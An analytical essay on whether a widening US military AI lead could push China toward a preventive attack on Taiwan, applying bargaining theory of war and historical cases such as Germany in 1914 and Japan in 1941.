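# Whether a growing US lead in military AI gives China a reason to attack first

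## What it means to attack because a rival is growing stronger

The United States and China are both building artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces, and analysts disagree about what would happen if the United States pulled well ahead. The disagreement centres on Taiwan, which China claims and the United States helps to arm.

One side holds that an American lead keeps the peace because Chinese leaders will not send an invasion fleet that they expect US forces to find and sink. The larger the lead, the surer they will be that an invasion would fail. The Trump administration takes this view in the White House's *2025 National Security Strategy* (2025). The strategy lists AI and autonomous systems among the fields that will decide future military power, and it treats "military overmatch", a margin of superiority too large to challenge, as the ideal way to deter a conflict over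 Taiwan. *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing* (Altman, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, also credited overmatch with restraining China. Paparo was speaking of American strength in general, though, and not of AI alone.

Critics reply that if Chinese leaders mean to take Taiwan at some point, and a growing US lead makes them expect to be much weaker against the United States in five or ten years, they have a reason to act before then. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that fear of an insurmountable American advantage from AI could push China to speed up its efforts to control the island. They also expect politics to remain the main factor in Beijing's decision, with AI adding pressure to an existing dispute.

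The first claim rests on deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail, rather than by threatening punishment afterwards. Karl Mueller, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), adds that poor odds deter a state only if it would lose a lot by trying. China would lose a lot by trying to invade Taiwan across about a hundred miles of sea, which is one reason denial is a natural strategy for Taiwan's defenders.

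### Taiwan

Taiwan has governed itself since 1949, when the losing side in the Chinese civil war retreated there, and it is now a democracy. The People's Republic of China regards the island as its own territory. Its stated policy is "peaceful reunification", but Hunnicutt of Reuters notes that Beijing has never renounced the use of force. The United States does not formally recognise Taiwan as a state, but the German broadcaster DW describes it as the island's main security backer. Washington sells Taiwan weapons, leaves open whether American forces would fight for it, and says it does not support any unilateral change to the status quo. Earlier statements used the word "oppose", but analysts at IGCC, a University of California institute, see no loss of American support in the new wording. Friction is routine. China held military drills around the island in December 2025 after what could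 be the largest US arms sale ever to Taiwan, according to Leung (2025), in *China stages military drills around Taiwan to warn ‘external forces’*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* opens with President Xi Jinping's warning to Trump in May 2026 that mishandling Taiwan could lead to conflict. The island also makes nearly all of the advanced chips that leading AI models run on.

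### Prevention and preemption

A state attacks preventively when it expects the balance of power to shift against it, a motive that the political scientist Jack Levy sums up in *Preventive War* as "better now than later". It attacks preemptively when it believes the other side is about to strike. According to Levy, leaders who preempt do not want a war but believe one is imminent, while leaders who act preventively want a war soon because they fear a worse war or a humiliating retreat later.

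Suppose State A's satellites show State B fuelling its missiles and loading bombs onto its aircraft, and A intercepts an order to attack at dawn. If A bombs B's airfields at midnight, that is preemption. A is responding to an imminent attack rather than to the long-run balance of power, and it would not have attacked if B had unloaded its aircraft.

Suppose instead that B announces a five-year programme to equip its forces with autonomous drones and a new targeting network. B's troops are in barracks, and B has no plan to attack anyone. A's general staff calculates that A would win a war over a disputed island this year but lose it in year six, so A lands troops there in the spring. This is a preventive attack. B has no strike to call off, and only an end to the programme would remove A's motive. Even a promise to stop might not satisfy A, since B could restart the work later. Theorists call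 this the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength.

The two cases differ in how much A would lose by waiting a month. In the first, A would lose its air force on the ground. In the second, it would lose almost nothing, and it could use the month, or a year, to find out whether the drones work, build its own, or negotiate.

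The Chinese attack that the critics fear would be preventive, as in the example of the five-year programme, because their argument does not require the US to be preparing a strike on China. Many people would nonetheless call it "preemptive", partly because the George W. Bush administration used that word in justifying the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The difference matters in practice. Mueller points out that a preemptive war may be legal, while a merely preventive one usually is not. The motive for a preventive attack also builds over years, which gives governments time to address it.

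Some doubt that preemptive and preventive attacks are worth distinguishing. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, says that academics who accuse politicians of blurring the terms struggle to separate them, and that much of the distinction is moral preference. The objection has some merit. Nobody can say how many days make an attack "imminent", and China's motive could change during a crisis. It might begin a blockade for preventive reasons and come to believe a week later that American missiles were on their way. But some cases are still clear, and an attack prompted by a shift in power that unfolds over five or ten years is clearly preventive.

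Two other kinds of attack come up in the same debates but differ from this one. In the first, the state that is ahead attacks. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that aggressors have often gone to war because a new technology promised them a quick and easy victory, and that AI could produce the same overconfidence. A preventive attacker acts out of fear of the future instead. In the second, the targets are the AI industry's data centres, chip factories and laboratories. Much of the recent writing on AI and preventive war concerns such strikes, meant to stop a rival from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of mental work. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability of war over AGI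 to be low in absolute terms, and think a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. Their finding is a reason for caution about the critics' argument, but it does not settle a question about Taiwan, which China wanted long before AI mattered.

### Two windows

Falling behind could trouble China in two ways. The first is the loss of a window of opportunity, a period in which a state can take something by force that it expects to be unable to take later. By this reasoning, an invasion of Taiwan might succeed today but fail once US forces have thousands of autonomous weapons in range of the strait and software that identifies every landing ship. China could have this motive even if nobody threatened it and its government felt perfectly safe at home.

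The phrase has other uses that can mislead. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick use "shrinking window of opportunity" to refer to the chip supply. As the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC builds more factories in Arizona, cutting the United States off from the island's plants would do less damage to American AI, though they doubt that the country can become meaningfully independent of those plants before 2030. American officers speak of the "Davidson window", named after Admiral Philip Davidson, who as US commander in the Pacific told a Senate committee in March 2021 that the threat to Taiwan would be manifest within six years. *‘Davidson Window’ Admiral Hopes He Was Wrong* (Altman, 2026) revisits that testimony as the date approaches. The preventive argument depends on a closing window, but the Davidson window opens because China is getting stronger, so the much-quoted year 2027 is not evidence for that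 argument.

The second worry is a window of vulnerability, a period in which a state is, or expects to be, open to attack or coercion by a stronger rival. Americans popularized the phrase in the late 1970s, when some strategists feared that accurate new Soviet missiles, each with several warheads, could destroy most of the US missiles in their silos in a single strike, and that the danger would last until new American weapons arrived. Others answered that US submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate, and a presidential commission largely accepted that answer in 1983.

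Chinese military researchers now write about their own missiles in similar terms. China has about 620 nuclear warheads, and its deterrent depends on enough of them surviving a first strike to hit back. *The New York Times* reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and found a fear that AI would help US forces detect, track and destroy China's missiles faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*). Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could cut the time the US takes to make nuclear decisions from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Imagining such threats is part of a military researcher's job, so these papers are weaker evidence of what Xi believes than of what people around him are reading.

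A growing American lead would close China's window of opportunity and open a window of vulnerability. Seizing Taiwan would address only the first, because it would give China the prize it feared losing but would not hide its missile silos. The distinction also matters for the definition, because Levy reserves "preventive war" for force meant to forestall the shift in power itself, and taking an island before the chance passes need not do that. By his standard, an attack driven purely by opportunity is not preventive war, though it follows the same "better now than later" logic. The broader definition given above covers both.

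### One technology against the whole balance of power

In *The War Ledger* (1980), the political scientists A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler set out the best-known theory of war and shifting power, which holds that great wars are most likely when a dissatisfied challenger draws level with the dominant state. They defined power much more broadly than weapons, as a country's total resources: its population, its productivity, and its government's ability to use both. They measured it mainly by national output. Power in this sense shifts over decades, as countries industrialise.

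A power transition is a change in which one state overtakes another, or pulls away from it, in overall power. Organski and Kugler worried about overtaking. On their account, a dominant state that pulls further away should make war less likely, because a challenger with no hope of winning has little reason to fight. Supporters of an American AI lead believe something close to this. According to the preventive argument, however, the danger comes from the state that is losing ground, in the years before the gap becomes wide.

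A country can gain a lead in one military technology without a power transition. China's economy could keep catching up with America's while its forces fell behind in targeting software. Such a lead can appear within a few years and disappear if the rival copies the technology. Levy accepts that a shift short of a full transition can still prompt a preventive attack, especially when it takes a state across a threshold. Acquiring nuclear weapons is the clearest example of such a threshold. He also expects complete transitions to be more dangerous than limited shifts, and permanent shifts more dangerous than temporary ones. The critics' case is much weaker if military AI is only an ordinary improvement in equipment, so they have to show that it resembles a threshold, or that Beijing thinks it does.

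A second difficulty is that in the standard preventive case the declining state is still the stronger one, and Levy observes that weaker states rarely attack stronger ones whose advantage is increasing. Whether this pattern applies to China depends on whether one compares overall power or the military balance across the Taiwan Strait. The United States has the larger nuclear arsenal and wider alliances, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick judge that China's rapid modernisation has tilted the balance across the strait towards Beijing.

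### What a military AI lead consists of

Military AI is a loose term. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, applies it to any AI system with a military use, including systems for decision-making, surveillance, communications and uncrewed vehicles. China's armed forces call their effort to adopt such systems "intelligentization". Four uses matter most for a war over Taiwan.

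- **Targeting.** Satellites, aircraft and ships collect more images and radar tracks than analysts can examine. Software sorts through them and flags, say, a shape that is probably a destroyer, so that a person can check it and a missile already in flight can receive an updated position.
- **Command.** The US Joint Fires Network is meant to connect sensors and weapons that belong to different services. AI in such a network can propose which ship, aircraft or battery should fire at which target. China is building its own version, according to Trevithick (2026), in *China’s Surging AI-Fueled ‘Kill Web’ Battle Networks*.
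- **Autonomous weapons.** An attack drone whose operator has picked out a vehicle can finish its flight by machine vision after jamming cuts the radio link.
- **Cyber operations.** A program can search an air-defence network for flaws and cut the connection between a radar and its missile battery just before a raid.

James Fearon describes an odd consequence of the last of these in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Commanders who suspect that an enemy is inside their systems cannot be confident that any complicated operation will work, and few operations are more complicated than landing an army on a defended coast. If both sides are about equally exposed, that doubt should make each a little more reluctant to start a war. If only one side is exposed, the other gains a large advantage, at least for a time.

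A military AI lead is an advantage in fielded capability of these kinds, in units that have the equipment and know how to use it, which is different from having the best AI models. A country can be strong in the underlying technology and still be slow to field it. *Taiwan's Tech Hurdles Threaten Military Capability and Potential Coalition Defense* (Chao and Bresnick, 2026) describes how Taiwan produces the world's most advanced chips, yet its armed forces are only beginning to adopt AI. Fearon writes that engineering, production, and a slow process of exercises and adaptation come between an idea and its use. This fielding lag, the time between announcing or inventing a capability and having it working in military units, is important to the preventive argument because announcements can alarm a rival at once, while the weapons that would stop it from attacking may be years away.

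## Why an expected loss of power can make war rational

A state that expects to grow weaker seems to have good reason to fight now, while a rival that expects to grow stronger has equally good reason to avoid war until then. The rising state could therefore offer the declining state enough to keep the peace in the meantime. An explanation of preventive war has to show why such an offer would fail. Political scientists have built a theory that explains this and also identifies when the offer would succeed.

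### Why states that could bargain ever fight

War destroys things that both sides value, so both would be better off with a settlement that matched the likely outcome of a war without the destruction. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this with two people who have to split $100. If they cannot agree, they can each pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, minus the $20), so both do better under any split that gives each between $30 and $70, a range equal to the $40 they would together spend on fighting.

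Suppose side A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost A a fraction a of the stake and B a fraction b. Both sides then prefer peace to war on any terms that give A a share between p − a and p + b. If A becomes weaker, p falls and the range moves down, but there are still terms that both sides prefer to war. A weak state should therefore expect a poor settlement rather than a war, and a large American lead cannot by itself explain a Chinese attack.

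Fearon needs three assumptions for this result. Both sides accept that there is some true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Their leaders do not like gambling with the survival of their states. And they can divide the stake finely, or make up the difference with money or concessions on other issues. Fearon thinks none of these assumptions is especially strong, which is why war is a puzzle.

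Secrecy is one answer to the puzzle. If both people in the example feel certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. They could tell each other why they expect to win, but each has a reason to exaggerate, and revealing a real advantage may destroy it. Military AI makes this problem worse. A navy can display its ships without making them less useful, but a commander who proves that a program can break into an enemy's air-defence network shows the enemy what to repair.

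The other explanation is the commitment problem, which does not depend on secrecy. Two governments can agree on who would win a war, both now and in ten years, and understand each other's aims perfectly, yet still fight because the rising one cannot commit to restraint once it is stronger. Fearon classifies preventive war as a commitment problem.

### How a shift in power defeats the bargain

Fearon's model of preventive war repeats the bargaining over many periods, which can stand for years. In the argument about military AI, China is the declining side and the United States is the rising side, whatever happens to their economies. The disputed stake yields benefits worth 1 each year, and five other quantities matter:

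- d, the discount factor, is the value today of a benefit worth 1 next year.
- p1 is the declining side's chance of winning a war now.
- p2 is its chance of winning from next year onwards, which is lower.
- c is what a war would cost it.
- x is the most that the rising side can concede to it this year.

If the declining side attacks now, it wins with probability p1, and the winner keeps the whole stake for good. A benefit of 1 every year is worth 1 + d + d² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − d). The war lowers the declining side's payoff by c whether it wins or loses, so an attack is worth p1/(1 − d) − c.

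After the shift, the rising side makes the offers, and it has no reason to offer more than the minimum that keeps the declining side from fighting. The declining side therefore gets what a war would then be worth to it, which is p2/(1 − d) − c.

If the declining side waits, it receives at most x this year and the reduced settlement from next year on, for a total value of at most x + d[p2/(1 − d) − c].

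The declining side attacks if the value of attacking exceeds the value of waiting. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and collecting terms gives the condition:

d(p1 − p2) > (1 − d)(x − p1) + (1 − d)²c

The left-hand side is the loss of power, discounted because it comes next year. The right-hand side contains the extra benefit the declining side can get this year by staying at peace and the cost of war, both of which discourage it from attacking. When x is 1, meaning the rising side can hand over the entire stake for a year, this is Fearon's condition rearranged.

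If d = 0.9, p1 = 0.5, c = 2 and x = 1, the whole stake is worth 10, and a war would cost the declining side a fifth of that. Attacking now is worth 5 − 2 = 3 to the declining side. Suppose its chance of winning is about to fall to 0.4. If the rising side surrenders the entire stake for a year, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × (4 − 2) = 2.8, so the declining side still attacks. To prevent the war, the rising side would have to surrender 1.2 times that year's stake.

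A better deal still exists. If the rising side paid its rival 0.31 every year for ever, the payments would be worth 3.1, more than the 3 the rival could expect from attacking, and the rising side would keep more than two-thirds of the stake without a war. But next year the rival will be so much weaker that it would accept 0.2 a year rather than fight, and the rising side could then cut the payment to that level. The rival can foresee the cut, so it does not believe a promise to keep paying 0.31.

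Fearon concludes from this that, contrary to the usual view of preventive war, a declining state may attack even if it does not expect to be invaded. It does so because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. For China, that peace would mean a much worse settlement over Taiwan.

### Why speed matters

If the declining side's chance of winning drops only to 0.45, waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × (4.5 − 2) = 3.25, more than the 3 from attacking. The rising side can then prevent an attack by conceding 0.75 of this year's stake.

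Suppose the declining side's power falls again a year later, from 0.45 to 0.4. Its total loss is now the same as in the case that led to war, but this time there is no war, because the rising side concedes enough each year to prevent it: 0.75 in the first year and 0.7 in the second. When the decline is slow, the rising side can spread its compensation over several years instead of having to fit it all into one.

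| Fall in the chance of winning | Most that can be conceded each year | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.4 at once | 1 | 3 | 2.8 | War |
| 0.5 to 0.45 at once | 1 | 3 | 3.25 | Peace |
| 0.5 to 0.45, then 0.4 | 1 | 3, then 2.5 | 3.25, then 2.8 | Peace |
| 0.5 to 0.45 at once | 0.5 | 3 | 2.75 | War |
| 0.5 to 0.4 in five yearly steps | 0.5 | 3 in year one | 3.02 in year one | Peace |

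Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large, rapid shifts in power cause bargaining to break down in much the same way across several kinds of conflict. Bargaining is sure to fail when the shift in a single period is larger than the surplus from peace, which is what remains after each side gets what it could secure by fighting.

Preemptive attack is a special case of war caused by an expected loss of power. If striking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, and its own prospects drop at once. A cyber weapon that could blind an opponent's radars for the first few hours of a war would have this effect on both sides in a crisis, even if neither had previously feared a long-run shift in the balance of power.

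Powell also describes how war can occur without a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may come to think that one war, followed by lower military spending, is cheaper than paying for deterrence indefinitely. An arms race in military AI with no end in sight could create this motive, although the expense of a war between nuclear powers would weaken it.

The cost of war, c, has only a weak effect on the decision to attack in Fearon's model. Raising c from 2 to 3 lowers the value of attacking by 1, but it also lowers the value of waiting by 0.9, because a state that finds war more costly will have to accept a worse settlement later. In the example of the fall to 0.4, c has to reach 4, or two-fifths of the stake, before the declining state stops wanting to attack.

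Initial strength has a clearer effect. If the declining side's chance of winning falls from 0.3 to 0.2, it is indifferent between war and peace. If it starts any lower, the same fall of 0.1 does not lead to war. This fits Levy's observation that weak states seldom attack stronger ones that are pulling away. The preventive argument is therefore most worrying if Beijing thinks it has a reasonable chance of winning now.

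None of these numbers is an estimate for Taiwan, and the thresholds depend heavily on how the bargaining works. Fearon assumes that the rising side takes every gain from peace once it is stronger. If the two sides instead split those gains evenly after the fall to 0.4, and war also cost the rising side 2, waiting would be worth 3.6 to the declining side even if it received nothing this year, so it would not attack. In Powell's version, the declining side makes the offers and war destroys a fraction of the stake. If that fraction is a fifth, very patient states fight only when power shifts by more than 25 percentage points. A larger expected loss of power still strengthens the reason to attack under these changes, but a fall of ten points is enough only when the declining side expects its rival to take all the gains from peace.

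### A stake that is hard to divide or concede

So far, the rising side has been able to concede everything for a year. If it can concede only half, so that x = 0.5, the fall to 0.45, which did not cause war before, now does, because waiting is worth only 0.5 + 2.25 = 2.75. Any sudden fall of more than about 2.2 percentage points is enough to cause war. A gradual decline can still avoid war, but it must be slower than before. Two yearly steps of 0.05 lead to war, while five of 0.02 do not.

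Taiwan may be a stake of this kind. Washington cannot hand the island to Beijing temporarily, and Taiwan's elected government could object to any attempt. Control over territory is also hard to take back. Fearon points out that land can be a source of military power, so a state may refuse a small concession for fear that it will make the next demand harder to resist. Control of Taiwan would give China a better position in the western Pacific and possibly some of the world's most important chip factories, so the United States has a strong reason not to offer the island as compensation.

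Fearon doubts, though, that many disputes are indivisible by nature. Princes used to sell and partition land, and the United States bought Alaska. Nationalism has made such bargains harder, so the obstacle is political rather than inherent in the territory. Powell argues that indivisibility is another commitment problem. Two states could settle even an all-or-nothing dispute by drawing lots, with the same odds that a war would give them, and both would be better off than if they fought. This fails because the loser of the draw would refuse to hand over the prize.

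The present arrangement in the Taiwan Strait gives neither side all it wants, which suggests that partial settlements are possible. Washington could offer Beijing concessions on arms sales, official visits or the wording of its policy, so x is above zero. Whether x is high enough depends on how much Chinese leaders value such concessions when they want the island itself, and that value cannot be derived from a model.

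### When nobody is sure that the shift is coming

The worked example assumes both sides know exactly when power will shift and by how much. With military AI, both are uncertain. Suppose the declining side's chance of winning will either fall to 0.4 next year or stay at 0.5, and nobody knows which. If the rising side can concede the whole stake for a year, the declining side attacks only if it puts the probability of the fall above about 78%. If the rising side can concede only half, that threshold drops to 22%. Doubt about whether AI will transform warfare therefore reduces the risk of attack, but by much less when the stake is hard to concede.

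*Peaceful Uncertainty* reaches a similar result from a more general model, in which states have to estimate future power from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but standard models predict too many of these wars because they assume states know how power will shift.

Uncertainty about when a rival will grow stronger can encourage a state to attack sooner. A state that knew its rival's new weapons would arrive in five years would gain nothing by attacking in the first year, because its chance of winning would be just as good in the fourth. But if it did not know the date, it could not safely wait until the last moment, and a cautious general staff might prefer to attack early.

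In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to invest in weapons. Earlier theory had attributed power shifts to economic growth, which no government can simply stop. If a rival can see a weapons investment perfectly, it can deter the investment by threatening to attack before the weapons are ready, and peace holds. But if the rival might miss the investment, a government is tempted to build in secret and reveal the weapons only after the balance of power has changed. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that anyone is building anything.

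Military AI falls between these cases. China knows that the investment is under way, because Washington announces its programmes and Congress debates the budgets, but it cannot see how good the software is. Its satellites can show how many drones are on an airfield, but two drones that look identical may differ greatly in what they can do without an operator, and an update could change that in a day. China would find it hard to verify American reassurances about what the software can do.

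The theory also makes it hard for critics to explain why the United States has gone ahead with an open investment if doing so invites a preventive attack. American officials may doubt that China would attack, or they may not expect the shift in power to be big enough to provoke it, though they could be wrong.

### From artificial general intelligence to ordinary military AI

Burdette and Demelash make the most systematic attempt to apply this theory to AI in a working paper, which has a counterpart from the research organisation RAND, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025) quotes the RAND framework's four variables in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes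 "excessive coercive demands" from a stronger rival as well as war, so the framework covers the bad peace that Fearon's declining state fears.

Three of the variables have close counterparts in the formula. The expected shift is the fall from p1 to p2, the cost of an attack is c, and a belief in inevitable conflict resembles the assumption that the rising side will take all it can. The effectiveness of an attack has a less clear counterpart. Fearon assumes that the winner of a war keeps the stake for good, so victory always secures what the winner feared losing. In reality, a state can win a battle and still face a rival that keeps growing stronger.

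RAND's researchers find that preventive attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to happen quickly and the first state to get AGI to keep its lead. Slow diffusion lowers the risk, because a state that is behind may think it has time to catch up. Clark concludes that much will depend on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced of AGI's enormous power.

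That conviction also helps explain why writers who start from the same theory disagree. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two mechanisms to AI far beyond human ability and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a race between the United States and China in which cooperation would produce the most growth but each side sabotages the other. Adding "wonder weapons" or the option of a preemptive strike makes the model even less stable. Burdette and Demelash, by contrast, think such a war is unlikely.

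All of this work concerns AGI, and its large numbers do not apply to better targeting software or cheaper attack drones. Those may improve American odds in a war without producing explosive growth, and a rival can copy many of them. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* warns that even AGI's battlefield value is easy to overstate, because armed forces under pressure adapt to whatever their enemy does. If so, the value of the systems the United States is fielding now should be at least as easy to overstate.

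The four variables also apply to conventional military AI, but with different values. The expected shift is probably smaller and slower, which makes an attack less likely. Higher costs also make it less likely, since a state might sabotage a data centre covertly but could hardly invade an island covertly. The perceived inevitability of conflict makes an attack more likely, because China and the United States already have a quarrel over Taiwan, whereas they have none over AGI. Chinese leaders who think the Taiwan quarrel will end in a confrontation anyway need less persuading that an early one is better.

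### The argument as a set of premises

Even a strong preventive motive seldom produces a war without help from other causes, as Fearon notes, citing Levy. More often it makes leaders readier to run risks in a crisis that began for some other reason. The claim that a growing US lead gives China a reason to attack Taiwan is therefore weaker than a prediction that China will do so. It rests on five premises:

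1. The US military AI lead will grow by a large amount, and quickly.
2. Chinese leaders believe that it will.
3. Waiting would cost China something it values, such as the chance to take Taiwan or its safety from American coercion, and Washington cannot credibly promise to make up for the loss.
4. An attack now would prevent that loss.
5. The costs of the attack, including the risk of nuclear war, are ones that Chinese leaders would bear.

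Beijing acts on what it believes, so it could attack if the second premise were true even if the first were false. Each premise can also be true to a greater or lesser degree, and a strong one can make up for a weak one. Leaders who expected a steep and sudden loss of power might accept harm from a war that they would never accept to avoid a gradual loss. But a steeper decline gives them no more reason to attack if attacking would not prevent any of the loss.

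## What states have done when a rival was about to grow stronger

The historian Hal Brands argues in The Wire China's *Hal Brands on Navigating America's Danger Zone With China* (2022) that states that want to change the international order are most dangerous when they start to fear their chance is passing. His examples are Germany before the First World War and Japan before the Second. Each had a rival whose armament programme was public and had a completion date, so its leaders could estimate how much weaker they would be if they waited. A fair test of the theory also has to include governments that watched a rival grow stronger, talked about attacking it, and held back.

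### Germany and the Russian army of 1917

In the summer of 1914 Russia's parliament approved a "Great Programme" that would add nearly half a million men to the peacetime army by 1917, an increase of about 40 per cent. France was also lending Russia money for railways towards the German frontier. Germany's war plan assumed that its army could defeat France in about six weeks, while Russia was still mobilising. If the new railways let Russia mobilise faster, Germany would have to fight both countries at full strength.

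Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, wanted to fight before that happened. Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, recalled after the war that in the spring of 1914 Moltke had asked him to steer policy towards an early war, because Russia would finish rearming in two or three years. Jagow said he refused. In July, with Europe in crisis over the murder of the heir to the Austrian throne, Jagow himself wrote to the German ambassador in London that Russia would be ready to strike in a few years and would then crush Germany by sheer numbers. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor, later admitted in private that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense".

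Historians disagree about how much weight to give that admission. Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that fear of Russia's rise was decisive and that German leaders deliberately brought the war about. This is his main example of a general theory that major wars are usually started by strong military powers that expect a deep and unavoidable decline. The German historian Fritz Fischer gave more weight to Germany's ambition to dominate Europe. A third view is that Berlin encouraged Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia in the hope that Russia would stay out, and accepted the risk of a wider war because fighting one then looked no worse than fighting it later. If so, the Russian programme made German leaders more willing to take that risk in a crisis that had begun for other reasons.

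Copeland's argument does not easily explain why Germany did not attack in 1905, when its odds were the best they would ever be. Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in revolution, and Germany was quarrelling with France over Morocco. One possible answer is that Russia's recovery was distant and uncertain in 1905, whereas by 1914 it had an expected date. Russia's programme was also partly a response to Germany's large army increase of 1913, so Germany caused some of the shift that Moltke feared.

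Another school holds that wars come from confidence. Pottinger and Turpin (2024), in *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, grant that worry about national decline influenced some leaders in 1914, but stress that governments on every side expected a short and victorious war. Some German commanders expected to defeat France mostly or completely within four to six weeks. This explanation is largely compatible with the preventive one, because a state that attacks out of fear of the future still needs some confidence in its present chances. Moltke thought his plan might work in 1914 but would not work in 1917.

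### Japan and the American fleet

In July 1940, the US Congress voted to expand the navy by about 70 per cent. Most of the big new ships would join the fleet from 1943 onwards. Japanese naval planners believed they needed a navy at least 70 per cent as strong as America's to have a reasonable chance in a Pacific war. Japan had about that much in late 1941, but the planners forecast that its share would fall to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944.

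Japan could clearly see that its chances in a war were getting worse, but it did not attack for another seventeen months. In July 1941 its troops moved into southern Indochina. The United States responded by freezing Japanese assets, and by August it had in effect stopped selling Japan oil. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from American suppliers and had reserves for two years at most. If it waited now, its fleet would run out of fuel, whatever the Americans built. In November, Prime Minister Hideki Tojo told a conference attended by the emperor that Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years if it did nothing.

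Japan had a peaceful option, because Washington would restore trade if Japan withdrew from Indochina and from China, where it had been fighting since 1937. Tojo's government thought those terms were as bad as losing a war, so it chose to fight rather than accept a bad peace, as the declining state does in Fearon's model.

Japan's admirals concluded from the naval forecast that a war with the United States should come soon if it had to come at all. The embargo convinced the government that it had to come. Japan also saw an opportunity, because Germany had overrun the Netherlands and France and left their Asian colonies, including the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, weakly defended. The case is therefore poor evidence that a growing military lead is enough to provoke an attack, but better evidence that a lead becomes dangerous when the leading state is also putting pressure on its rival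 in some other way.

According to a Hoover Institution essay, a single American fleet in the Pacific was larger than all the other navies in the world combined within three years of Pearl Harbor. Sinking battleships in Hawaii did not slow American shipbuilding, and the forecast of 30 per cent for 1944 was too optimistic.

Smaller wars have started for similar reasons. According to *Power Shifts and Escalation* (Fravel 2008), Pakistan attacked India over Kashmir in 1965, while India was modernising its army after losing a war to China, because Pakistani leaders thought it would soon be too late. In all these cases the attacker could count the men, ships or divisions its rival would gain, but China cannot count American software this way.

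### Rivals that the United States allowed to arm

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. American officials knew that the monopoly would end, but US intelligence thought 1953 was the most likely date. Some officers argued for striking first. According to the Office of Net Assessment study on preemption, the idea never got a serious hearing, probably mainly because Americans had a moral aversion to starting wars. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has found more interest in preventive war among officials of the early 1950s than the study suggests.

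They also doubted that preventive war would work. In May 1949 a committee of US officers estimated that the planned atomic attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not force a surrender and would leave the Soviet army able to advance into Western Europe. NSC 68, a secret strategy paper of April 1950, rejected preventive war because many Americans would find it repugnant and Moscow would probably fight on.

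A second opportunity came in the early 1960s, when China was close to building a nuclear bomb. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President John F. Kennedy took the danger very seriously, and in July 1963 had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action. Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study then concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance in Asia too little to justify the political and military risks of a strike. American intelligence also could not be sure of finding every important site. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation, and China tested one the next month.

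Moral scruples clearly mattered in the Soviet case. But in both cases, nobody could show that an attack would stop the shift in power for long, and the United States had a tolerable alternative, because it could still deter the Soviet Union and China after they had the bomb. Japan's leaders in 1941 thought they had no such alternative.

### Counts of wars

Preemptive wars are very rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter examined the interstate wars since 1816 and found three in which the attacker struck mainly because it expected to be attacked very soon. The Carnegie Council lists these as the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967. Some scholars doubt that the Six-Day War qualifies, and Copeland treats the First World War as preventive rather than preemptive.

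Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, counts preemptive and preventive wars together and gets a much larger share. He classes 19 to 33 per cent of 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 as one or the other, with a best estimate of 29 per cent. The share is higher after 1945 than in the nineteenth century.

Lindley inferred states' motives from databases instead of studying the decision behind each war. The databases label a state as revisionist if it wants to change the status quo, and he assumed that a state content with the status quo must be acting out of fear if it attacks a revisionist one. The databases have no usable information on how soon the attacker expected trouble, so he cannot separate preemption from prevention. The method also tends to miss revisionist states that attack early because they expect to weaken, such as Japan in 1941. It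 would probably leave out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan too.

Lindley found that the states that started preemptive or preventive wars had, on average, less than half the power of the states they attacked, whereas revisionist attackers were at least twice as strong as their victims. This is a reason not to rely on American superiority alone. Although weaker states may rarely attack stronger ones that are pulling away, as Levy observes, when a satisfied state does start a war, it is often the weaker side.

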